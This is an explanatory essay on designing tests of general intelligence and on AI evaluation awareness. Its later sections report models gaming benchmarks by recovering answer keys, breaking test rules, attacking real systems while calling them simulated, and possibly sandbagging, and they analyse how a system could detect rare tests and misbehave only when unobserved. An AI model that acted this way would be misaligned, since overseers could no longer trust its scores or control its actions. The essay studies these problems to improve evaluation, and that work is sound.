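Examiners could avoid relying on a judge's imagination by having a computer invent the tasks. An early attempt, the C-test, generated letter series of increasing complexity. In a simple one, a, d, g, j, the next letter is m. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But other researchers showed that relatively simple specialised programs could do well on IQ tests, and such programs could do well on the C-test too. Their developers, like the calculator's, did not need to know the particular series in advance.

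Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, therefore replaced series with interactive environments. In one very simple environment, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. Nobody explains the rule, so the chimpanzee has to learn it from the rewards.

They started from the work of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as performance across all computable environments. Legg and Hutter gave each environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This favours simple environments so heavily that those with a K of 4 or less would receive about 95% of the weight. An examiner could not apply the definition directly, because K cannot be computed in general and there are infinitely many environments to test.

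Hernández-Orallo and Dowe measured complexity by adding the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its slowest response time, which a computer can calculate. They kept only environments in which random play earns zero on average and in which the player can always still affect the rewards. Their test then runs as follows:

1. Start at complexity 1 with a very short time limit, such as a microsecond, because the examiner does not know how able or how fast the system is.
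2. Choose an environment of about the current complexity. Never use the same one twice, so that the system cannot benefit from remembering it.
3. Let the system play until time runs out, and record its average reward, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. Raise or lower the complexity by half the reward, as a proportion. From complexity 8, a reward of 0.5 leads to 10 and a reward of −0.5 leads to 6. Lengthen the time limit by half.
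5. Repeat until the examiner decides to stop. The score is the average reward over all the environments.

The time limit grows from a microsecond to a second in about 34 rounds, so the test soon reaches the pace of a human player. The procedure also discourages a system from failing on purpose to get back to easy environments, because the complexity falls in proportion to the negative reward, which counts towards the final score.

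The examiner could publish every detail of this procedure without giving away the test, because a developer who knew how the computer generates environments would still not know which ones it would produce.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of a simplified version on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning, a basic program that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The trial did not adapt the difficulty or account for speed. Each participant played in seven environments with three to nine cells, for 350 moves in total. Two computer-controlled figures, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards. Players had to work out which figure was which and predict where they would go.

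The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. A score of about 0.25 is weak evidence of general intelligence if a basic learning program is as likely as a university researcher to get it.

The comparison favoured Q-learning in one respect. The researchers had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions, on other random environments. The people had no comparable practice. Q-learning had therefore been tuned for this kind of task, although not on the environments used in the test.

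Seven short environments are also a small sample. But the researchers doubted that a longer test would help the people, who found the most complex patterns very difficult, while Q-learning improves with many repetitions. They suspected that the result came from how the test generated environments. Random generation mostly produces simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction, so people could make little use of their prior knowledge or social skills.

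Random tasks can still separate some systems. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports a test on environments made from randomly sampled programs, with 10,000 samples for most systems. As the researchers had expected, the more sophisticated learning programs scored highest, followed by simple ones and then a random player. The test compared only artificial systems, so it does not conflict with the human result. Randomly generated environments may measure learning from scratch quite well but miss much of what makes people generally intelligent.

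Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted environments in which knowledge gained in one task would help with the next. They also worried that tests full of language and facts, like *Jeopardy!*, might reward stored knowledge more than the ability to learn.

### Tasks that are new to the developer

Chollet had people design the tasks and limited the knowledge the tasks require. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A developer with enough training data or enough hand-written rules can give a system almost any particular skill, so the skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence. He therefore required test tasks to be new to the developer as well as the system.

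The original ARC collection contained 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Chollet published 800 of them, half for training and half for evaluation, and kept 200 private. The puzzles were meant to need only basic knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as how objects behave, how to count and what simple shapes look like. Each puzzle had its own rule, so learning the rule for one would not solve another.

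Developers could still study the 800 published puzzles, generate more and train on them. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 reveal less about what kind of task to expect, but the leading models' scores on the private games still rose steeply between March and September 2026.

Memorised solutions cannot easily explain that increase. The models may have become better at working out unfamiliar games in general, or developers may have spent the six months preparing them for small games without instructions, since they knew the test would take that form. Because the public and private games differ, the broader ability is more likely to explain much of the increase. An examiner could learn more from the same models' first attempt at a quite different kind of task, before anyone had published examples of it.

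A single score also leaves out how the system reached it. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues point out that most tests measure performance at one moment, although a general system has to adapt to tasks its designers did not foresee. They suggest plotting performance against training time and checking whether knowledge from one task speeds up learning in another. Two systems might both reach 90% on a new task, one after ten attempts and the other after ten thousand. If they started with the same knowledge, the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

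### Ng's secret job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work without revealing it beforehand. The candidate, which may be a computer or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. The judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

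Ng wanted to avoid fixed test sets because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. He also wanted to stop rewarding imitation. Programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which is no use to a caller who wants an operator to solve a billing problem.

Ng hoped his test would give developers a clear target. A system built to meet a target can often do so without having the ability the target was meant to measure (Goodhart's law). This is less likely here because the judge can choose from so many jobs, and a developer who prepared a system for every job people can do remotely would have come close to building a general one. Developers can still predict that the job will last a few days, need no physical work and produce results that a judge can assess. They would probably start with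 common office jobs, so a judge should choose uncommon ones.

The amount of work required is a larger problem. One job is too small a sample, and if each job took three days, even 20 would require 60 days of skilled work for the human comparison. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because many intelligent people with a day of training would do worse than a skilled operator.

### How secret tests wear out

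Each use of a secret test gives away part of it, because even a developer who never sees the questions can learn from the scores.

Suppose a private test has 100 questions, always in the same order, with four options each. After every attempt, the developer learns only the total score. The developer can submit option A for every question, then change the first answer to B. If the score rises, B is correct, and if it falls, A was correct. If it stays the same, one more attempt with C shows whether the answer is C or D. Repeating this for each question reveals all the answers in at most 201 attempts, without anyone reading a question. Examiners can prevent this by limiting attempts and changing the order, but every score they report still helps the developer choose between versions of a system.

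A kind of task stays secret only until its first use. After one call centre test, every developer knows to train for call centres, even if the next judge writes new calls. A reader of *The flawed Turing test* made the same point about clever questions, arguing that a judge who thinks of a decisive one has to assume that a designer can also think of it, or read about it, and add the answer.

A random generator can produce an almost endless supply of new questions, but a developer who has the generator can practise on its output indefinitely. Tasks that people invent can be much less predictable, but each one takes work to design and becomes less useful once developers learn what it involves. An examiner with a limited budget could use a generator for routine measurements and save the invented tasks for occasions when a false pass would have serious consequences.

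## How a system recognises a test, and what that does to its score

A question that no developer could have prepared for can still look like a test question. Examiners tend to write tidy, self-contained questions whose answers they already know, while people at work are often vague, paste in half-finished files and change their minds halfway through. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first report of a model noticing such a difference to 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated that part of a retrieval task was "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A system with this evaluation awareness may perform differently in a test than in ordinary use, which would make its score a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere.

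### Asking, reading and looking inside

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript, the full record of an exchange with an AI system, and ask whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. The answers show whether the model can tell the two apart when asked, but not whether it would have considered the question unprompted.

Researchers measure how often models bring up being tested without being asked by counting such remarks in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Li and colleagues collect several of these counts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. The rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% while Anthropic was training Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts give only a lower limit on how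 often models consider that they are being tested, because a model does not write down everything that affects its answer. Models that produce no written reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but they did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers into which it converts text as it works. They record this activity for some prompts that suggest a test and others that suggest a real user, then build a simple classifier that separates the two without relying on what the model writes. Outsiders can build one only for open models, whose developers have published the model itself.

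### Twelve models and 746 transcripts

EvalDetectBench asks models whether a transcript comes from a test. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Some are chats, and others show agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. The study covered 12 models and 13 benchmarks.

Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, each with two possible answers. The researchers chose each model's questions from a list of 20, using the set that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. The questions range from direct ones about whether the exchange was a test to indirect ones, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world. A transcript's score is the fraction of answers that point to a test, so three out of five gives 0.6.

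The researchers summarised each model's scores as an AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer releases scored higher in each company's family, rising from 0.76 to 0.89 at Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 at OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 at Google. Part of Anthropic's rise may reflect model size, since Haiku is its line of small models. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

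In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. They used different transcripts and questions, so comparing their figures with the newer ones is a poor way to measure progress. The best model in EvalDetectBench dates from February 2026, and several generations have followed it.

Li and colleagues warn that asking a model about tests may itself make transcripts seem more test-like to it. They chose AUROC partly because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it stays the same if the question makes every transcript seem more test-like by the same amount. This protection fails if the question affects some transcripts more than others, for instance if it mainly affects ambiguous conversations with real users.

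The researchers treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The measurement is itself a capability test, so a model could hide its evaluation awareness by deliberately giving wrong answers.

The wording of the questions also matters. Using one fixed set of questions for every model understated some models' AUROC by as much as 0.08. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive behind the exchange in transcripts from a set of programming tasks, it almost never chose testing, but when asked where the same exchanges came from, it chose a test at least 89% of the time. Both answers are defensible if the tasks began as real bug reports, as those in SWE-bench Verified did.

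Scores can also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. In a separate experiment, six models judged records of real coding work that each of the six had produced. All the records came from ordinary use, so the scores should not have depended on which model wrote them. But every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's records the least test-like. They scored 0.41 on average, against 0.53 for the GPT models' records and 0.60 for the Gemini models'. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and this hardly changed when the researchers had the judge rewrite the last few messages. If most of a study's ordinary transcripts came from Claude, its tests would stand out more and every model would seem better at spotting them. The effect can even change the models' ranking, so small gaps between companies are not meaningful.

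In the same experiment, the models acting as judges mistook records of real work for tests roughly half the time, with an average score of about 0.5 across those records.

### Whether evaluation awareness is one ability

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran eight experiments on a pool of 37 open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the 37 beat chance, while the smallest models were close to guessing. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, below the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues had reported for people.

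Each tenfold increase in model size made a modest difference of about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason at length before answering had no reliable effect; the difference was less than 0.015 in every pair the researchers compared.

Many of the successful models were probably recognising the format of benchmark questions, which often include multiple-choice options and stock phrases that real users seldom type. Nayan and colleagues therefore used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some test questions read like casual messages and some ordinary requests looked like benchmark items. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, leaving both no better than guessing. An examiner could probably hide a test from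 either model by rewriting the questions in a casual style.

Format may also explain some of the leading models' success. EvalDetectBench's test transcripts tend to be short questions and answers, while much of its ordinary material is coding sessions.

To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 tasks, describing each once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was described as real and 10.7% when it was described as hypothetical. But compliance stayed at about 11%, and most of the former refusals became ambiguous answers.

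In a larger experiment, 35 models received 200 harmful requests, in their original form and with four kinds of added framing. Of the 140 resulting comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant change. The largest increase was in Qwen2-7B, which complied 30 percentage points more often when the framing called the situation hypothetical. A cruder scoring method, which looked for keywords in the answers, found only one significant change.

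Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when the prompt insisted that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more cautious whenever the prompt raised the stakes, rather than only when it mentioned a grader. The experiment measured their response to a sentence about testing, which may differ from their response to a test they recognise for themselves. It tested conduct, so it does not show how recognising a test affects a capability score.

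The paper compares six measures, including how well a model spots tests, how much framing sways it and how clearly its internal activity separates the two settings. If evaluation awareness were one ability, models that ranked high on one measure should rank high on the others. Only one of the 15 possible pairs of measures was significantly correlated. In that pair, models that were better at spotting tests resisted the framings less (a correlation of −0.79). With so few models, weaker correlations could have been missed, but a strong common ability should have produced more than one significant correlation. An examiner therefore can't tell from a system's AUROC how much its behaviour would change in a test.

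Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap between what happens inside a model and what it writes. They studied six open models. To build a classifier, they took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the model's internal activity, a, at the end of each. The average difference between the members of a pair gives a direction, v, and the classifier measures how far the activity for a new prompt x points that way:

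v = (1/16) × Σ (a[real user] − a[evaluator])

score(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

The score is high when a prompt resembles ordinary use and low when it resembles a test. The researchers scored real chat messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, at least one layer, or stage of processing, separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7.

The models hardly ever mentioned being tested. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 answers to the honesty questions from each model for signs of test awareness, and at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed none. There was also little correlation between the two measures of which questions gave the test away. It never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a randomly chosen direction produced.

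These results might mean that the models detect a test without mentioning it, or that the classifier responds to something else, such as the difference in style between chat messages and benchmark questions. When Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed a model's activity towards the evaluator side, it wrote more about being tested, which supports the first explanation. This is not conclusive, because a direction built from sentences about an evaluator might make a model talk about evaluators even if the model doesn't use that direction to recognise tests.

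They also followed two models through their training. The internal distinction was already present after initial training on a mass of text, grew when the developers first trained the models as assistants, and then levelled off. This fits Nayan and colleagues' finding that instruction training matters more than model size.

### Suspicion in the newest models

The latest figure for a leading model comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

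This figure measures how often the model suspected a test, not how well it could tell tests from ordinary use. Its meaning depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use, a comparison OpenAI has made for its own models using real traffic. If Mythos 5.2 wondered about tests in 10% of ordinary conversations, the suspicion would be 9.6 times as likely in a test, and so a useful sign of one. If it wondered in 90% of them, the suspicion would be less than 1.1 times as likely in a test, and nearly useless as a sign. In either case, an examiner could not assume that the model believed the test was ordinary work.

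A model may also think about testing without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's attempt to trace the effect of such thoughts in its audits of model conduct. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and another model then rates the transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's sense of being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

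cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model became more careful because it suspected a test and others in which it took a risk because it thought nothing was real. A reader who wants to correct for the effect knows neither its size nor its direction.

### Scores that rise by shortcut

A system that recognises a test can infer that an answer key exists. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records a case, which emerged in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and recovered the answers. The model obtained the answers during the test, so removing BrowseComp from its training data would not have prevented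 this.

The effect on the score was small. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that a better method of detecting cheating flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and ran those questions again. The team still answered eight correctly, and the team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the new method flagged three answers, which Anthropic marked wrong without a second attempt, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

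The eight repeated successes show that a system can take a shortcut even when it has the skill. They also show why an examiner has to read how a system reached its answers, since a right answer looks the same in the results whether or not the system took a shortcut. Anthropic's original check had missed all of these cases.

AISI looked for cheating more systematically in its tests of hacking skill. In each test, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, and rules limit where it may look and what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action that breaks these rules or goes outside the task to take a shortcut. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking a system that was not the target. An automated monitor reviewed everything the models did, and every model it checked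 sometimes tried to cheat, although no prompt told it to.

More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones. AISI concluded that the rate depends a good deal on how a developer trains its models. The monitor probably missed some attempts, so the true rates may be higher. AISI also has people review the transcripts behind its published scores, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. But the evaluation group METR found that cheating significantly affected its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

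When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

A system can cheat without evaluation awareness, simply because it will try anything that might complete the task. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

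Such persistence may take more ability than answering the original question. Armstrong's unfair examiner might even give credit for it, since nobody planned for the system to look for the answers. But the examiner would have to know that it happened. An examiner who counts a recovered answer as a solved problem gives the system credit for the wrong skill.

### Scores that fall on purpose

A system can also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have reason to if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, retrain it or delay its release. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the reverse, using software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

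AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence of any doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's report dates from December 2025, and leading models have since become much more capable.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because successful underperformance looks like a genuine failure. Cheating leaves traces, such as a visit to a page that contains the answers, but a system can underperform just by making the kind of mistake that every system makes. Researchers can look for incriminating remarks in its written reasoning, but the results from AISI and from Heidari and colleagues show that a model can leave a lot unwritten.

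### What a pass and a failure still show

If a system passes a test by doing the task rather than looking up the answer, the result still shows that it can do the task, whatever it believed about its situation. But evaluators can no longer conclude from a failure that the system lacks the ability.

For the wider question of general intelligence, the table uses the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 100 of them general. It shows what happens if some general systems fail on purpose or some narrow systems find the answers.

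| | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Probability of being general after a pass | Probability of being general after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every system does its honest best | 90% | 2% | 83% | 1% |
| Half of the general systems that could pass fail on purpose | 45% | 2% | 71% | 6% |
| General systems fail as often as narrow ones | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow systems find answers | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1% |

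When half of the able systems hold back, a pass is weaker evidence of generality but still good evidence. The meaning of a failure changes more in relative terms, because a system that fails is now about five times as likely to be general as before. If general systems always imitated narrow ones, a pass would provide no evidence about generality. Shortcuts weaken a pass in the same way as a developer's preparation does, but in this example they barely change how informative a failure is.

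An examiner needs to check how a system got the answer when it passes, and needs a reason to think it was trying when it fails. A test the system did not recognise would provide that reason, at least by ruling out underperformance that depends on recognising the test. This matters most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because the argument then depends entirely on the model's failures.

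### When a system takes reality for a test

A system may also mistake real events for part of a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

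In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most people use to install software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, stating in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed them to be part of the exercise. By September it regretted making such strong claims based on the models' own words. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. It had also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that the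 setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a way that favoured finishing the task.

Not all of the other models fit this description. An internal research model spent a long time checking its surroundings, wrongly decided it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model almost never questioned this assumption.

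AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. The model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

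A model that says it is in a test may be mistaken or making an excuse, so a count of such remarks can overstate its evaluation awareness as well as understate it. The incidents are better evidence of capability, because Mythos 5 did get into the database, whatever it believed at the time.

Its conduct is harder to judge from further tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If the systems had been real, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly called them simulated and carried on, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that examiners treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the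 model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

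## Choosing the moment of a test at random

The timing of a question can reveal that it is a test, even when the question looks exactly like ordinary work. If an examiner tests a system on the first Monday of every month, the developer can run it with extra computing power that day, and a system that can read the date can behave differently. Random timing removes this clue. It also makes the results a fairer sample of how the system usually performs.

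### Three schedules

Suppose an examiner wants to run a test about once every ten days. The examiner could fix the date at day 10, secretly pick one of the ten days at random, or draw lots every morning with a 10% chance of a test that day. The table gives the chance of a test on each day if there has been none so far.

| Day | Fixed date | Random day within ten | Daily draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
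| 5 | 0% | 17% | 10% |
| 8 | 0% | 33% | 10% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

If the examiner picks one of ten days at random, the chance of a test rises with each day that passes without one, from 1 in 10 on the first day to 1 in 9 on the second and certainty on the tenth. A system that has counted nine days without a test can predict the test as surely as if the examiner had announced the date. If the examiner instead makes a separate random draw each day, with a 10% chance of a test, the chance stays at 10% and counting days doesn't help the system predict the test.

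Engineers who measure the internet have the same problem. Paxson (1998), in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, warned that periodic measurements are easy to anticipate, and that someone might change how part of a network behaves just while the measurement lasts. Picking a random moment within a fixed window helps, but the moment becomes highly predictable once most of the window has passed. Paxson preferred to draw the waiting times from an exponential distribution, which works like the daily draw but in continuous time. A computer picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

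wait = −ln(U) / λ

where λ is the average number of tests per day. With λ = 0.1, a U of 0.5 gives a wait of about 7 days and a U of 0.05 gives about 30.

The long waits are a drawback. If each day has a 10% chance of a test, there is a 35% chance of no test in the first ten days and a 4% chance of none in thirty. *Advanced Sampling* (Fabini and Morton, 2014) recommends capping the wait when a long gap would itself change how the network behaves. But if the system knows that no wait exceeds 30 days, it can be sure of a test after 29 days without one. Similarly, if it has been announced that there will be exactly 12 tests this year, the system can stop expecting tests after the twelfth.

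Examiners with few staff cannot always test on a randomly chosen day. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a way to plan visits for five inspectors, with an average of five days between visits to the same place. The method rejects any plan in which the gaps between visits differ significantly from an exponential distribution.

Fixed dates are sometimes better than random ones. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who pays for each inspection of a firm whose quality changes over time. Fixed dates encourage "window dressing", in which the firm makes an effort before each inspection and slackens afterwards, so a constant chance of inspection costs least if the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working. Regular reviews are better if the regulator mainly wants information, because a random inspection may come so soon after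 the last one that there is little new to learn. When both aims matter, the best policy is to wait for a set period after each inspection, then inspect some firms at once and the rest at random, with a constant chance.

The quiet period works for firms because quality changes slowly, so a firm that slackens may still do worse at the next inspection. An AI system can behave differently from one request to the next without leaving anything for a later test to detect, so an examiner should be wary of giving it a predictable period without tests. The informational argument applies better to AI systems. A model changes mainly when its developer updates it, so an examiner could test it at every update and use random tests in between to check that the developer is still running the same model in the same way.

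### The surprise examination

*The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (Chow, 1998) describes a well-known puzzle in which a known last day also causes trouble. A teacher announces a surprise examination for next week. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday night they would know it was coming. With Friday ruled out, they would know by Wednesday night that it was coming on Thursday, so Thursday is impossible too. They rule out every day in this way and conclude that there can be no surprise examination. The teacher then holds it on Wednesday, and they are surprised.

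By 1998 philosophers and mathematicians had published nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle without agreeing on a solution, though most people think they see the mistake at once. One group looks for the mistake in the meaning of the announcement. To rule out the days before Friday as well, the students have to read it as a statement about itself: there will be an examination, and nobody can deduce its date in advance from this very announcement. Logicians can express that statement formally and prove that it contradicts itself, so the teacher presumably meant something weaker. Another group questions the students' assumption that they will know all week that the announcement is true. If there had been no examination by Thursday night, they would have good reason to doubt it. Chow considers both approaches reasonable.

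If the examination must take place by Friday and has not happened by Thursday night, the students can predict it, so their backward reasoning starts by ruling out Friday. If the examiner instead makes a random draw each day, with no last day, the students can never be sure in the evening about the next morning, and they have no day to rule out first.

In exchange, the teacher can no longer promise an examination that week. With a 10% chance each day, five school days will pass without one 59% of the time. But the teacher can announce the whole schedule without contradiction, and the students still cannot predict the day.

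### Why random times give a fair sample

Tests given on a regular schedule can mislead even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly for most of the day, but only 60% during the eight busiest hours, when the company gives each answer less computing time. An examiner who tests it at 3 a.m. every day will always measure 90%. Tests at random times would average 80%, since the busy hours make up a third of the day.

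Even 80% overstates the share of users who get a correct answer. If two-thirds of all questions arrive in the busy hours, that share is only 70%. To estimate typical performance, the examiner should therefore choose random requests rather than random moments. Paxson calls this geometric sampling, in which every event has the same fixed chance of being measured.

Such a sample is unbiased, which means that its estimates are right on average, although any one of them may be too high or too low. Let x be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let N be the number of requests, and let p be the chance that the examiner checks any given request. The expected number of correct answers among those checked is p × Σx, and the expected number of checks is p × N. Dividing one by the other gives

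(p × Σx) / (p × N) = Σx / N

which is the true share of correct answers. The calculation works because p is the same for every request. If the examiner were more likely to check requests from the quiet hours, p would not cancel out.

The size of the error depends on the number of checks. If the true share is 80%, an estimate from about 300 random checks will fall within 4.5 percentage points of it 19 times in 20.

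Probes, which are single test items placed among ordinary requests, give a narrower result than checking answers to real requests. Asking the same kind of arithmetic question at 300 random moments in a week gives a fair estimate of the system's arithmetic over that week, but does not show how well it would draft a contract.

### What a system can infer from a suspicious request

Random timing keeps the date from giving a test away, but the request itself may still contain clues. How much a system can infer from a clue depends partly on how common tests are. By Bayes' rule,

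odds of a test = (share of tests / share of ordinary use) × likelihood ratio of the clue

Suppose 1% of a system's interactions are tests, and the system has a detector that flags 99% of tests and 5.4% of ordinary use. These are roughly the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on conventional tests and real ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The likelihood ratio is 99/5.4, or about 18, and the odds of a test after a flag are

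(1/99) × 18.3 ≈ 0.185

which is a probability of about 16%. In 10,000 interactions, the detector would flag 99 of the 100 tests and about 535 of the 9,900 ordinary requests. A detector that almost never misses a test is therefore wrong about five times out of six when it raises a flag.

A sharper detector changes this quickly. The table keeps the 99% detection rate and varies how often the detector flags ordinary use by mistake.

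| Ordinary use flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged interaction is a test, if 1% are tests | The same, if 0.1% are tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 18 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.54% | 183 | 65% | 16% |
| 0.054% | 1,833 | 95% | 65% |

Making tests ten times rarer roughly cancels out a tenfold improvement in the detector. However rare tests are, making them rarer doesn't help against a clue that appears only in tests, such as a question the system recognises from a published benchmark. If the examiner could disguise the tests so well that the detector flagged only 5.4% of them, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the system would learn nothing from a flag.

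Rare tests are easier to game than the 16% figure suggests, because the absence of a flag is also informative. With the original detector, only about one in 9,400 unflagged interactions is a test. A system that misbehaved only when it saw no flag would behave well in 99% of tests and could still misbehave in almost 95% of ordinary use. It could treat every flagged request as a test without being sure that any of them was, and would lose little by doing so if occasional good behaviour barely interfered with its aims.

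Mistaking real use for a test is riskier for a system that hides its ability. If it failed on purpose whenever it flagged a test, it would also fail about one real user in twenty, and the developer might notice. Rare tests therefore protect better against deliberate underperformance than against pretended good conduct. In either case, the examiner gains more by making the tests harder to recognise.

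### How many probes it takes to catch a rare fault

Making tests rare also means waiting longer for enough of them. If a fault occurs with probability p in each probe, and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n probes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs 1% of the time, 100 probes have a 63% chance of catching it, and 299 have a 95% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3/p probes, where p is the fraction of the time the fault occurs, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand times needs about 3,000.

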